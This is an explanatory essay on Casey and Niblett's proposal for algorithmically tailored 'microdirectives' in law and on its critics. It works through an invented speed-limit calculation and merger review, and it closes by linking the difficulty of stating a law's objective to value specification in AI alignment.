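# Anthony Niblett on machine-made law and its bearing on AI governance and alignment

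## How microdirectives would work and what their authors claim for them

A microdirective is a legal instruction for one person in one situation, which a machine derives from an objective lawmakers have set. A driver's dashboard might show her the exact speed the law allows her at that moment, given the road, the weather and her experience. Two law professors, Anthony Niblett of the University of Toronto and Anthony J. Casey of the University of Chicago, began to present the idea in 2015 and have since developed it in a series of articles. Legislatures have always had to choose between precise laws and flexible ones, and Casey and Niblett think machines will make the choice unnecessary.

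Niblett is an economist and lawyer with a Harvard doctorate in economics and a law degree from Melbourne, according to his University of Toronto faculty page, *Anthony Niblett*. He is the first holder of a Toronto chair in AI and technology, which a Google executive endowed, and he co-founded Blue J, which sells AI software for tax research. Blue J raised $167 million in one recent funding round, according to Law Times' *Google partnerships head creates AI and technology chair at U of T*. Such a company gains when lawyers and officials come to trust software to interpret the law.

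### Rules and standards

Lawmakers who want safe roads can enact a rule or a standard. A rule, such as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, fixes the law's content before anyone acts. A standard states the law in general terms, such as "drive reasonably", and a judge supplies the content after the act. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal economist Louis Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone has to gather information and settle the details in advance. Standards cost more to use, because each person has to work out what the law demands before deciding what to do, and an adjudicator has to work it out again afterwards. Kaplow added that people who can cheaply learn how a rule applies to them are more likely to act as the law intends than people under a standard.

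Lawmakers do the work of writing a rule once, but people must interpret a standard every time they apply it. Rules therefore work better where the same situation comes up constantly, as it does on roads. Standards suit rare and varied situations, because a judge needs to decide only the cases that arise.

Rules also fit some cases badly. A limit of 55 miles per hour stops an experienced driver from going faster on a dry, empty highway, where more speed would do no harm, and it lets a novice drive at 55 in fog. Lawyers call the rule over-inclusive in the first case and under-inclusive in the second. Lawmakers could add exceptions for fog, traffic and experience, but each exception takes research to get right and makes the law harder to learn. Kaplow distinguished how much detail a law contains from whether its content is set before or after the act. A rule could in principle be as detailed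 as any judgment, but in practice nobody could draft it and no driver could read it.

A standard ought to fit better, since the judge hears all the circumstances, but the driver does not know which judge she will face or what that judge will think reasonable. Casey and Niblett add that judges make mistakes, disagree with one another, judge with hindsight and sometimes pursue aims of their own.

### From an objective to a command

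Casey and Niblett's solution, in *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2015), is to have machines do the drafting that humans cannot. The legislature first enacts little more than an objective, so the law on paper looks like a standard. For traffic, the objective might be a weighted balance of safety and travel time, though both authors stress that the weights are hard to state. An algorithm then uses data on past driving and its results to predict which speeds best serve that balance in different conditions. From these predictions it builds a vast catalog of specific commands, one for every combination of circumstances. Finally, when a driver sets out, the system identifies her circumstances and sends her the matching command before she acts.

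"Self-Driving Laws" (Casey and Niblett, 2016) gives the example that later writers tend to repeat, and Eliot (2020) quotes it at length in *Robustness and Overcoming Brittleness of AI-Enabled Legal Micro-Directives*. In the example, a woman who has been driving for twelve years may go no faster than 51.2 miles per hour at 3:27 on a wet Tuesday afternoon. The limit shown on her dashboard changes with the weather, without any change to the statute. If the legislature changes the objective, all the microdirectives update at once, with no further statute or court ruling.

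Microdirectives need three technologies to work together, and *Self-Driving Contracts* (Casey and Niblett 2017) matches each to a cost it lowers. Prediction lowers the cost of drafting, because a computer can foresee and store far more contingencies than a person can. Communication lowers the cost of compliance, because a phone or dashboard delivers only the line that applies, sparing people from searching a catalog too large to use. Monitoring lowers the cost of enforcement, which requires someone to observe both the conditions a command depends on and what the person then does. In public law, that observer is the government or its contractor. The surveillance is part of the design, because an official system can set a limit for a driver with twelve years' experience on a wet road only if it can identify the driver and the location.

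The two authors also give a more everyday illustration, using a series of traffic signals. A yield sign is a standard, because the driver must judge when she can safely go and a court judges afterwards whether she was right. A stop sign is a rule, and a clumsy one, because she must stop even at three in the morning with no other car in sight. An ordinary traffic light fits the situation somewhat better because its command changes. A smart traffic light adjusts its commands using data about conditions at the junction. Written out in full, the law of the smart light would be a long list of conditions about traffic flow, weather, the hour and the distance between vehicles, but the driver sees only red or green.

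That last step matters most to the proposal because it lets a complicated law be simple to obey. In Kaplow's terms, a microdirective is arguably an extremely complex rule that has become easy to write and follow, rather than a new kind of law. Casey and Niblett come close to this view when they describe the contractual version as, technically, an immensely detailed term with virtually no gaps. The smart light is a modest example, since it shows the same color to every driver in the lane and uses no information about them individually. To set a limit of 51.2 miles per hour for one person, the state would need personal data and a prediction about that person, and most of the controversy is about that move to personalized law.

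Some car insurance contracts were already partly automated by 2017. Casey and Niblett point to insurers that offered customers a device to record how fast, how far and when they drove, and then adjusted the price. The parties agreed on a method for setting the price, and a machine calculated it. Casey and Niblett acknowledge that these schemes were primitive, since only future prices changed and drivers could opt out. Under a more advanced contract, drivers would receive instructions while driving on how to lower their risk.

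### The case for microdirectives

Their first argument is that, if the algorithm predicts well, a microdirective catches only the cases that the law's purpose covers, which no short rule can do. This gain does not depend on rules as personal as an individual speed limit. In *Micro-Directives and Computational Merger Review*, Casey and Niblett (2021) apply the idea to the system under which companies notify competition authorities of planned mergers. That system covers some mergers unnecessarily and misses others that it should catch. The authorities already model the likely effects of mergers, so better prediction would extend what they do now, and Casey and Niblett argue that feasibility is not the greatest hurdle.

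Casey and Niblett cite bail decisions as evidence that machines can beat human judgment at fitting law to individuals. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared judges' decisions, mainly in New York, with a machine-learning system's predictions, and found that using the system could reduce detentions and crime by those released. The result is real but fairly narrow, because the algorithm assessed a risk that researchers could measure, for a decision whose stated purpose is unusually clear.

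The next advantage is certainty. Under a standard, a person learns what the law requires only after acting, perhaps in court. She would receive a microdirective while she can still comply, so she would not have to guess what a judge would call reasonable or pay a lawyer to do so. Microdirectives would also provide more certainty than most actual rules, because a rule gives certainty only to those who know that it exists.

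The most original argument is about commitment. A government that enacts a standard keeps the power to decide what the law meant after it has seen who broke it. Officials can use that power to punish people they dislike, to favor one side, or to call a choice careless because it happened to turn out badly. An algorithm set in advance removes that power. Casey and Niblett explain this for contracts by imagining that the parties settled every possible dispute on the day they signed and sealed each answer in an envelope labeled with the event in which to open it. The parties don't know what the envelopes contain, but they know that nobody will write an answer later based on who would win. In public law, the government would likewise bind itself to the law's content before it knows whom that content will hurt.

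An ordinary rule also commits a government in advance, but it invites evasion. Tax is the usual example, because advisers search a public rule for gaps. In a 2019 essay on personalized law, meaning law whose requirements vary with the person it binds, Casey and Niblett suggest withholding some microdirectives until the taxpayer has acted. The government would be committed in advance, as under a rule, but the taxpayer would not know the specific requirement and would have to follow the law's spirit, as under a standard. Taxpayers would lose the certainty that Casey and Niblett elsewhere count among the chief benefits of microdirectives. The two accept this loss, and would delay disclosure only where evasion is a bigger worry than uncertainty. In some fields, lawmakers will therefore have to choose whether to disclose a microdirective when they commit to it or only after people have acted.

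The envelope comparison is harder to defend for machines that learn, because such a machine may decide two similar cases differently after taking in new data between them. Casey and Niblett reply, in a footnote, that the answer still existed in advance if the new data counts among the circumstances of the second case. This is logically sound but less useful to someone planning ahead, who can ask the system what it would require in a given situation and still not know what it will have learned by the time she gets there. Casey and Niblett also point out that courts change their precedents, but this is one of the faults of courts that the machine was supposed to fix.

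Casey and Niblett also answer the objection that nobody would agree to terms no human has read. They observe that people already do so when they sign a contract of several hundred pages, or one that promises "reasonable efforts" and leaves an arbitrator to decide what those are. Moving the unknown terms into software therefore changes little. This argument is persuasive for contracts between companies, but it applies less easily to legislation, because a citizen never signed the statute and cannot choose to deal with a different legislature.

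### What they predicted and what they recommended

The University of Toronto's copy of Niblett's curriculum vitae lists a talk called "The Death of Rules and Standards" in Rome in July 2015, and the working paper followed that November. "Self-Driving Laws" came out in 2016, before the longer article appeared in the *Indiana Law Journal* in 2017. "Self-Driving Laws" predicts, in a passage Eliot quotes, that law will "ultimately" exist as a catalog of tailored directives and that lawmakers will no longer need to choose between rules and standards. In the same year, Niblett and two Toronto colleagues, Benjamin Alarie and Albert Yoon, put the forecast more cautiously, as a hypothesis about how law is made, learned and followed. The Living Library's *law in the future* reproduces that passage.

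By 2017 Casey and Niblett had qualified their claims. They called the use of microdirectives in private contracts "immediate and certain" but said the public-law version was years away, and they acknowledged "well-grounded skepticism" about whether legislating in this way would succeed. They expected slower progress in public law because people are warier of constant monitoring by a government than by a business. The 2019 essay is more qualified still. It treats the microdirective as the extreme case of personalized law, useful for bringing problems into view, and concentrates on how lawmakers would set an objective and how the law's content would reach citizens. Casey and Niblett also say there that conventional lawmaking may well survive where a society does not agree on what a law is for.

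All of this is forecast, and Casey and Niblett's recommendations are more limited. In 2016 they wanted the consequences for morality, privacy and autonomy dealt with before microdirectives arrived. They described as dystopian a further step in which machines physically restrain people instead of giving them commands. For example, a microdirective would tell a doctor that surgery is unwise and that operating would be negligent, while in the dystopian version the surgical equipment would switch itself off. In 2019 they asked that government either supply the algorithms itself or regulate the private firms that do. They also proposed deciding whether to adopt an algorithm by comparing it with a human judge and with a blunt rule, rather than rejecting it merely for being imperfect. Human lawmakers would continue to choose the objectives.

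They do not urge legislatures to replace statutes with software in any of this, but their forecasts are closer to advocacy than their recommendations alone suggest. In the 2017 article, as Eliot quotes it, they expected the technology to make law "more flexible, more consistent, and less biased", which is plainly not a neutral description. In 2019 Niblett gave a public lecture titled "Why We Should Not Fear 'Machines' in the Legal System".

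Later commentators have added to the original idea. Schneier on Security's *AI Microdirectives Could Soon Be Used for Law Enforcement* (2023) correctly reports a prediction, but ties it to automated enforcement and offers the copyright takedown notice as a present-day microdirective. Casey and Niblett separate the command from its enforcement, and their self-driving contracts still need a court to enforce them. A related body of work has moved from predicting changes to proposing them. Alarie and Abdi Aidid's book *The Legal Singularity* (2023) concerns a future in which machines resolve nearly all legal uncertainty. Markou's *Engineered Autopoiesis* (2026) treats it as a plan for redesigning legal institutions and denies that the outcome would be a perfected legal order. Alarie has often written with Niblett, and the two projects overlap considerably, but an objection to that plan counts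 against Casey and Niblett only where it also applies to what they proposed.

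## Why critics say law needs people who give reasons

Several legal scholars object to microdirectives because one could suit a driver's situation perfectly and still come without a reason she could understand or dispute. More accurate predictions would not meet their objection, which concerns who makes legal decisions and how those people account for them.

### A person who can explain the decision

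In *A Rule of Persons, Not Machines*, Frank Pasquale (2019) points out that law consists of language. Lawyers argue about what words mean, and the looseness of ordinary words lets courts deal with situations nobody foresaw. Programmers write code to remove that looseness. Pasquale also thinks the legal system owes anyone it rules against reasons they can understand, given by a person who takes responsibility for them. He argues that removing judges and officials only passes their choices to the people who write the software. He therefore wants particular people to explain algorithmic judgments and answer for them.

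This is a claim about the rule of law, the ideal of government by general, public and stable laws that bind officials as well as citizens. Pasquale draws on the constitutional scholar Richard Fallon, who distinguished several versions of the ideal. A formalist version requires law to be a clear instruction that exists before anyone applies it, and a microdirective meets that requirement better than most statutes do. A version known as Legal Process also requires fair procedure, review by a court, and a reasoned account of how existing law leads to the result in the particular case. Pasquale charges that people who want to automate law pursue the formalist version and neglect the others.

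Pasquale accepts some uses of legal software. He borrows a distinction from economics to separate software that substitutes for lawyers from software that complements them. A search engine that finds cases is a complement. So is an analysis that alerts judges to their own bias, such as a study that found they granted parole more often after lunch than before it. Pasquale prefers complements when much is at stake, but he thinks a chatbot that issues fishing licenses makes sense. He also accepts that replacing lawyers may be worthwhile in small matters where people would otherwise get no help.

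Early in the article Pasquale quotes Casey and Niblett as examples of legal futurists, but most of his evidence comes from products and projects that already existed. Of these, tax software is the most relevant to microdirectives, because it also makes a complicated law easy to obey. Pasquale reports an argument by the legal scholar Lawrence Zelenak that Congress used to spare most taxpayers intricate calculations because they had to do them on paper. Once software did the calculations, legislators stopped sparing them, and many people can no longer work out how their own tax bill is calculated. If citizens saw only a number on a dashboard, legislators would have even less reason to keep the underlying law simple.

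His examples of private legal services apply less well to microdirectives. In 2015, the estate-planning questionnaire from LegalZoom, which sells legal forms online, did not mention the special problems of workplace retirement accounts, which a will often does not control. DoNotPay, a chatbot for contesting parking tickets, disclaimed liability for its mistakes, whereas a lawyer would have had to answer for them. Both companies offered legal advice that could be wrong. An official microdirective could not misstate the driver's duty in the same way, because whatever it required would be her duty. She would therefore have even more need of someone to complain to.

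Pasquale also describes The DAO, an investment fund that ran on a smart contract, an agreement written as code that carries itself out. In 2016 a hacker exploited a flaw in the code to take about $50 million. On a strict view the withdrawal was valid, since the code permitted it. The organizers changed the system to return the money to investors, and had to justify the change in ordinary language. Pasquale expects similar trouble if states replace their registers of car ownership with a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly. A thief who copied an owner's digital key could transfer the title, so the state would still need its own records. These cases are awkward for Casey and Niblett's argument about commitment, because people who like to bind themselves in advance change their minds when the code produces a result that almost none of them wanted.

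### How far Pasquale's argument reaches

The last part of Pasquale's article comes closest to discussing microdirectives. It describes two ways to automate legal judgment. A program can search past cases for patterns and predict the next ruling without explaining why judges ruled as they did, or programmers can write the law as rules for a machine to apply. Pasquale thinks using prediction creates pressure for formal rules, because people want to know why an outcome occurred, and he cites Casey and Niblett at this point. He wants to preserve the middle ground, where judges apply standards they can put into words and nobody has settled the outcome beforehand.

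Some history supports his view. In 1947 the US Supreme Court accepted that agencies may develop the law case by case, because they cannot foresee every problem. The Social Security system later adopted a grid of preset factors for deciding disability claims, which might have looked like a step toward automation, but officials soon needed discretion again to handle the variety of applicants.

Much of this criticism does not apply to Casey and Niblett's traffic example. Pasquale says that no one can fairly extrapolate the thinking of past decisionmakers to every new situation, but the traffic system would learn from driving and its results, so it would not have to imitate a judge. The point about unforeseen problems does apply. A machine may be able to calculate a speed for conditions it has never met, but it cannot allow for a passenger who urgently needs a hospital unless someone thought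 to include such cases.

Considered only as an argument about responsibility, Pasquale's argument excludes just those microdirectives for which no named person is responsible. An agency could appoint an official to publish the system's objective, data and test results, and to answer complaints. That official could probably explain a limit of 51.2 miles per hour about as well as a legislator can explain why an ordinary limit is 55 and not 54.

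The right to a reasoned review is harder to accommodate. A driver might appeal because the system had mistaken her for a novice, and correcting that error would not undermine the proposal. She might instead argue that the command was unreasonable in her circumstances. If a judge could accept that argument, she would get the reasoned hearing that Pasquale wants, but the state would regain the power to decide after the event what the law meant. Casey and Niblett wanted to remove that power, so they can meet Pasquale's demand in full only by giving up part of their argument.

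### Law and management

Endicott and Yeung (2021), in *The Death of Law?*, answer Casey and Niblett more directly. Timothy Endicott teaches law at Oxford and Karen Yeung at Birmingham. They assume for the sake of argument that the technology would work, although they doubt it. They object that law governs through general rules, whereas a microdirective controls one person's conduct on one occasion, which they call management. Parents manage in this sense when they give each child chores that suit her abilities and the rest of her day. Endicott and Yeung think that if microdirectives became the dominant way of ordering society, as Casey and Niblett predicted, the result would no longer be law.

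So far the dispute could be only about the word "law", which a supporter of microdirectives could simply give up. Endicott and Yeung therefore use two principles to show what people would lose. The principle of private agency requires the state to treat people as capable of deciding and acting for themselves, by giving them legal power over their own affairs in certain crucial respects. The principle of public agency requires a community to make itself capable of acting responsibly, by having officials and institutions that take demonstrably reasoned action on its behalf, again in certain crucial respects. They admit that they cannot list those respects in full, so their argument relies heavily on examples.

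Endicott and Yeung also concede much of Casey and Niblett's complaint about existing law. They call a decision arbitrary when it does not respond to the reasons that ought to govern it. General rules are arbitrary to some extent because they are over- and under-inclusive and draw lines that could as well have been drawn elsewhere. Vaguer laws leave room for officials to act capriciously. Endicott and Yeung accept both faults for the sake of having a government that acts for reasons and can account for what it does.

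Endicott and Yeung would not insist on that trade-off for drunk driving. A law against driving while dangerously impaired would match its purpose exactly, but drivers would depend on each officer's judgment of their condition. A fixed limit on blood alcohol gives the police something they can measure, but it lets some badly affected drivers stay on the road and stops others who are hardly affected. A machine that assessed each person's driving as it happened could avoid both problems by telling her when she was unfit to continue. Endicott and Yeung mention privacy as a possible drawback but don't think such a machine would necessarily breach either principle.

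The critics approve of smart traffic lights, Casey and Niblett's everyday illustration, for a similar reason. The community needs drivers to take turns, but in the critics' view it does not need an official to take responsibility for whose turn comes at a given moment. That view is a little too simple, since someone has to decide how long pedestrians should wait so that cars can keep moving. A personal speed limit seems close enough to the drunk-driving case for the critics to allow it too. But they reject the prediction that such commands will take over most of the law.

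### Inheritance and the vote

Endicott and Yeung's main example of personalization that goes wrong is inheritance. The legal scholars Ariel Porat and Lior Strahilevitz proposed a new way to divide the property of people who die without a will. Researchers would ask volunteers how they wanted their own property divided, compare the volunteers' data with the dead person's, and infer what she would have preferred. Endicott and Yeung reply that a will matters because it is something a person does, not just evidence of her preferences. If a computer sent your uncle a present because it had correctly inferred that you were fond of him, he would have nothing to thank you for. They extend the idea to a machine that registers two people as married because it predicts that the marriage would satisfy them, which they treat as plainly absurd.

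The uncle and the marriage are persuasive examples, but they go well beyond what Porat and Strahilevitz proposed. Under their scheme, everyone could still write a will, and a person who had not written one would have made no choice for the computer to override. Endicott and Yeung have a different argument against the actual proposal, that inheritance law may have aims of its own, such as providing for children or keeping a family housed. A legislature could put those aims into the computer's objective.

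Casey and Niblett's microdirectives are even further from the computed will, because they tell a driver what the law requires and leave her to do it. By itself, a command to drive at 51.2 miles per hour interferes with her agency no more than a 55 mph sign does. Endicott and Yeung acknowledge, in a footnote crediting the philosopher Joseph Raz, that tailored restrictions could increase freedom where they replaced a general ban. The principle of private agency is therefore a strong objection to software that marries people or disposes of their property, but a much weaker one to software that issues instructions.

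Endicott and Yeung's strongest example is the vote. A minimum voting age is a crude test of maturity, since some people below it would vote responsibly and some above it do not. If a machine could assess each person's intellectual and emotional capacity without error, then by Casey and Niblett's standard of fit it should replace the voting age. Endicott and Yeung think this would be far more arbitrary than the present rule, because the state would be acting on differences between citizens that it should not consider. By setting a single age, the community refuses to rank its members' judgment when it shares out political power. Because the rule's bluntness is part of its purpose, better prediction would not improve it.

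The principle of public agency raises a broader difficulty for microdirectives. Under Casey and Niblett's scheme, the legislature would still perform a reasoned public act by choosing an objective. Endicott and Yeung reply that if the state merely orders people to obey whatever a machine produces, it becomes less responsible for the substance of the law. How much less depends on how far the objective determines the law's content. If two competent teams could derive speed limits of 51 and 58 miles per hour from the same objective, the legislature would not have chosen either number.

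### Predicting what a court would decide

Endicott and Yeung apply the same principle to courts. Niblett's colleague Benjamin Alarie had argued that software could predict with great confidence whether a Canadian tax court would class a worker as an employee or an independent contractor. If the prediction is that good, the state could make it binding and save the cost of a hearing. Endicott and Yeung call such a binding prediction an adjudicative microdirective.

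Endicott and Yeung test the idea by imagining a senior tribunal with a large backlog. The tribunal could pass its simpler cases to a junior tribunal of newly qualified lawyers, who would sometimes reach results that the senior members would not, or it could adopt a machine that predicted the senior members' decisions perfectly. Endicott and Yeung choose the junior lawyers. Those lawyers would listen to both sides, weigh the arguments against the law and give a judgment, whereas the machine would only report what such a process would probably have produced. They think a technical account of how the program reached its output would not help, because it would describe a calculation and not a reason for deciding the case that way.

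On this view, a litigant has to accept some risk of a worse result in exchange for a hearing, and a worker who needed a quick and correct answer about her tax status might reasonably prefer the machine. Endicott and Yeung had assumed that neither tribunal's decisions could be appealed, but they say in another footnote that a machine decision with a right of appeal to people might be compatible with the rule of law. Such appeals would also help because a program that learns from judgments needs judges to keep producing them, particularly in unusual cases. Endicott and Yeung warn that reliance on past patterns could stop the law from developing.

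These critics wrote before language models could draft a plausible judgment in a few seconds. That ability weakens any claim that a machine cannot put reasons into words. It is a weaker reply to Endicott and Yeung, who want someone to have made the decision for those reasons, or to Pasquale, who wants a person to take responsibility for them.

### Surveillance, secrecy and speed

The legal scholar Jonathon Penney and the security technologist Bruce Schneier focus more on what life would be like under such a system. In their 2023 Slate essay, also published on Schneier on Security, they imagine a government that constantly tells people how to cross the street, how fast to drive and what they may say online. The system would record anyone who ignored an instruction, and prosecutors would use the record as evidence.

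Their most useful example is the breathalyzer. Endicott and Yeung value the device because an accurate reading, honestly taken, protects drivers from an officer's whim. Penney and Schneier point out that American courts have found serious flaws in breathalyzers and their software, and that manufacturers and courts often refuse to let defendants examine the code. A microdirective would make the problem worse. A driver could obey her own command without seeing anyone else's, but to show that the system had treated her unequally, she would need to know which commands it gave other people in the same position. Penney and Schneier doubt that anyone could find and understand all the relevant commands in a constantly growing body of law.

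They also offer the copyright takedown notice as a microdirective already in use. Software searches the internet for material that seems to infringe copyright and automatically sends notices demanding its removal. Like a microdirective, the notice is specific to the recipient and requires an action. The comparison is loose, though, because a takedown notice is normally a copyright holder's accusation about something already online, while a microdirective would be an official command that arrived before the person acted. The example is better evidence about automated enforcement, since it shows how easily software can accuse many people and leave them to prove their innocence.

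Penney and Schneier cite research, some of it Penney's own, that found that personal legal threats or commands from an authority can discourage people from speaking or acting freely. Casey and Niblett might answer that vague laws also frighten people into silence, and that a clear instruction could reassure them. That may be true of a tax deduction, but it is much less likely when the police message someone about what she may say. Penney and Schneier would confine such systems to routine administration and to regulation that puts no fundamental rights at risk, and would require that people can understand how the systems work.

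Markou adds an argument about time. He aims it at Alarie and Aidid's "legal singularity", but it applies to any law that arrives and changes in real time. He borrows the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between expectations that are revised when events contradict them and expectations that are kept. A weather forecaster who expects sun and gets rain revises the forecast, but a legal system that forbids theft keeps the rule when someone steals and treats the theft as a breach. Legal rules do change, but slowly, through appeals and later cases, and the delay gives people time to contest them. Markou fears that a constantly updating system would treat law like a forecast.

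A traffic system that learned from disobedient drivers could behave in this way. If enough of them drove at 60 without accidents, it might raise the limit, though nobody had decided that breaking the law should count as a reason to change it. Lawmakers could prevent this by freezing the model for a year at a time, which would make it somewhat less accurate. Markou also argues that automation moves discretion into choices about what to measure, which data to use and how to handle exceptions. If he is right, officials could still use those choices to favor a group, even if setting the algorithm in advance stopped them from favoring a person after the event.

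### The replies so far

Casey and Niblett appear not to have answered any of these critics directly. Their 2019 essay, *A Framework for the New Personalization of Law*, centers on two questions, neither of which is about who gives reasons to a citizen who objects. They called their analysis "positive rather than normative", so they could reply that they were only making a forecast. That would not answer Endicott and Yeung, who dispute the forecast itself by denying that what it describes is law.

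The nearest thing to a reply comes from a book by Alarie, Niblett's frequent co-author, and Aidid. In Markou's summary, they accuse Pasquale of elitism for treating lawyers as members of a vocation rather than service providers. They cite evidence from US federal courts that human reasoning produces predictable injustices, especially for women and people of color. They add that computational law uses the same established rules and facts as lawyers do. The evidence about courts is a fair answer to anyone who compares software with an ideal judge. It does not answer Pasquale's demand for reasons, because when a judge gives bad reasons, an appeal court can examine and reject them.

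Cary Coglianese, who also defends personalized law, proposes the simpler test of whether it is better than today's imperfect system of rules. That test is sensible for speed limits, since officials can compare accidents and journey times. It helps much less with trials and voting rights, where the critics dispute what "better" means.

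## Can lawmakers state an objective precisely enough for a machine?

Casey and Niblett doubt that lawmakers can always say what a law is for, which their scheme requires. In 2019 they wrote that the lack of an agreed purpose would probably be the biggest obstacle to personalizing law.

Legislators can pass ordinary laws without agreeing on their purpose. Some may support a speed limit of 55 miles per hour to prevent deaths and others to reduce pollution, and the statute need not mention either aim. The legislature can also require people to drive reasonably and leave judges to work out the purpose. Leaving the purpose unstated is useful because a majority can often agree on a number even when it can't agree on the reason for it.

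An algorithm that searches for the best speed needs a way to tell better results from worse ones. Mayson (2022), in *But What Is Personalized Law?*, describes the change as a move from rules that prescribe conduct to rules that prescribe a social outcome, such as a level of risk. Casey and Niblett define an error as an application of the law that fails to achieve the law's objective, so without an objective nobody could say whether the machine had made a mistake.

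An incomplete objective can be worse than none. Casey and Niblett point out that an algorithm told only to minimize accidents would set the speed limit at zero, because no car could then move. Lawmakers also have to include travel time, and perhaps fuel and pollution, and give each a weight.

### A speed limit from invented numbers

Suppose a driver makes a trip of 10 kilometers and her time is worth $30 an hour. At a speed of v kilometers per hour, the time costs 300/v dollars. Suppose also that the expected harm from accidents, in dollars, is v²/1440. All these figures are invented. The total cost of the trip is

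300/v + v²/1440

At 60 km/h the time costs $5 and the expected harm is $2.50. Driving more slowly would lose her more in time than it saved in harm, and driving faster would add more harm than the time saved was worth. The total is lowest where v³ = 216,000, so the best limit is 60, but it would be zero if the calculation left out the cost of time.

If the harm term doubles, the lowest total comes where v³ = 108,000, so the limit falls to about 48. The term might have doubled because this driver is twice as dangerous, or because lawmakers have decided to value safety twice as much when setting everyone's limits. The algorithm would produce the same limit either way, so the driver could not tell from the 48 on her dashboard which had happened. Accident records could show that she is dangerous, but no data could show how much delay a community ought to accept to prevent an injury.

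The weights need not be perfect. In this example, a lawmaker who set the harm term 10% too high would lower the limit by only about 2 km/h. Political disagreements can be much larger than a 10% error. If one party valued safety eight times as highly as another, its limit would be 30 km/h instead of 60. So legislators who roughly agree could probably state a traffic objective precisely enough, but greater precision would not help those who disagree.

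Valuing drivers' time at $30 an hour is also a choice. If lawmakers valued each driver's time at her own wage, someone earning $15 an hour would get a limit of 48, the same as the driver who was twice as dangerous. Someone earning $60 would get 76. This might follow from a simple sum of costs and benefits, but many people would find it outrageous.

That result illustrates an objection by the Oxford legal scholar Horst Eidenmueller. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Ariel Porat had argued that personalized law could serve whatever goal a lawmaker chose. Eidenmueller (2022) replies in *Why Personalized Law?* that the most natural justification for personalized law is welfarism, because both start from the individual. Welfarism judges laws only by their effects on people's well-being, and he considers it a highly problematic philosophy. He would therefore give personalized law a limited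 role and have the state concentrate on controlling how powerful companies personalize their dealings with people.

Casey and Niblett could answer that lawmakers are free to value everyone's time equally or to include fairness in the objective. The scheme does not strictly require welfarism, but lawmakers must say how much of one aim they would give up for another, unless they make one an absolute limit. Minutes and injuries are easier to trade off than equal respect, so in practice the method probably favors the aims that welfarists already count.

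### What merger law is for

Disagreement over a law's aims is central to *Micro-Directives and Computational Merger Review*. In the United States, companies planning a large enough merger must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Department of Justice. In 2021 this duty covered nearly all deals worth more than $368 million and many worth over $92 million. Over the previous two decades, the agencies had received an average of more than 1,600 filings a year, cleared about 97% without a second request for information, and challenged about 2%. Even the harmless deals involved fees and a wait of up to 30 days, while a merger that created a monopoly in a local funeral market might be too small to report.

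Under automated review, the companies would enter their details into a program that also held market data. The program would estimate, for example, the probability of a large and lasting price rise. It could clear low-risk deals at once and send the others to officials. Casey and Niblett expect the agencies to start with the easy cases and automate more as they come to trust the results.

The agencies could train the program on their own decisions, since they received more than 30,000 filings between 2001 and 2020. It would then reproduce their past practice faster and more consistently, which is useful only if that practice was mostly right. They could instead train it on what happened to prices, quality and innovation after mergers, including mergers that nobody had to report. Those data could reveal harmful mergers that went ahead, but not harmless ones that the agencies blocked, because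 a blocked merger has no effects to measure.

The agencies would then have to say what counts as a mistake. The usual American answer is that merger law should maximize consumer welfare, a goal that Casey and Niblett show is ambiguous. After Facebook bought Instagram, users still paid nothing, so regulators would have to look for any harm in advertising prices or lost privacy. Another merger might lower prices but weaken privacy, or raise prices now but fund research that benefits customers later. The agencies would have to specify how much of one benefit the program should give up for another.

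Other countries add further aims. South Africa's competition law is meant to distribute ownership fairly among racial groups, and Canada's is meant to give small and medium-sized businesses an equitable chance to take part in the economy. Canada also allows some mergers whose efficiency gains outweigh the harm to competition. Its tribunal may consider the difference in income between consumers and shareholders, and give consumers' losses more weight than shareholders' gains. The tribunal can set those weights case by case, but a program would need them in advance.

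Casey and Niblett conclude that this disagreement is the main barrier to full automation. It need not prevent partial automation. Many of the filings that the agencies clear would probably be harmless under any plausible objective, whether it concerned prices, privacy or small business. A program could test each deal against several objectives and clear only the deals that met them all. The dispute would then matter mainly for the remaining deals, though people who think the agencies have been far too lenient would want that group to be large.

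Casey and Niblett also warn defenders of the present system that data might show the agencies have pursued conflicting aims for years, which they think would cast doubt on the law's legitimacy. Critics could reply that a law may reasonably serve several aims and that officials should balance them when a case arises.

### Copying past judgments

Casey and Niblett suggest that where lawmakers cannot agree on an objective but are broadly satisfied with the courts, the state could make predictions of judges' decisions binding. In the worker-classification example that Endicott and Yeung criticized, lawmakers would struggle to say how much weight tax revenue, employment and fairness should each have, but they can see where judges have drawn the line between employees and contractors. The predictions would also be more consistent than the judges, because the occasional eccentric ruling would have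 little influence on them.

The two authors identify four weaknesses in this method. It does not suit a law whose purpose shifts over time. It removes the quirks of individual judges but reproduces any bias they share. Once the program replaces the courts, it has few new judgments to learn from. And in areas that people rarely litigate, there are too few cases to copy.

A further puzzle, described in a footnote, is what the state should do when the program predicts that 60% of judges would hold a defendant liable. If the state holds every such defendant liable, it turns a 60% risk into a certainty, which changes how careful people will be and what they will accept to settle a claim. If it instead makes each defendant pay 60% of the damages, it keeps the average payment the same but departs sharply from existing legal doctrine.

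Copying rulings also mixes judges' beliefs about the facts with their values. Suppose a judge ruled that 48 km/h was the fastest reasonable speed for the driver in the invented example. A program could not infer from that ruling alone what speed the judge would allow an ordinary driver. It would be 60 km/h if the judge thought this driver was unusually dangerous, but 48 if the judge simply valued safety highly. More cases would help only if the records showed what each judge believed about the facts. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledged a similar difficulty in their bail study, since a decision that looks bad may reflect a different goal.

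Niblett returned to the limits of prediction in a 2024 essay with Albert Yoon, which Vivo, Katz and Ruhl (2024) summarize in *A complexity science approach to law and governance*. Niblett and Yoon divide legal disputes into disagreements about the facts, about which rule governs, and about how a rule applies to agreed facts. They expect AI to help most with the last kind. They consider it less useful for disputed facts, partly because the relevant information is often private, and for disputes about which rule should govern.

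The essay is about lawsuits, but it is also relevant to the shortcut. Past judgments can show how courts have applied a settled test for employment. They are much weaker evidence about whether that test should exist, which is often what people disagree about when they disagree about a law's objective.

### The same problem in AI alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Part of it is value specification, the problem of stating a goal so that a system pursuing it does what people want. Casey and Niblett linked this problem to lawmaking in 2019. They warned that an imprecise objective can lead to perverse outcomes and cited a passage from *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI. They did not develop the point, and the more detailed comparison that follows is not theirs.

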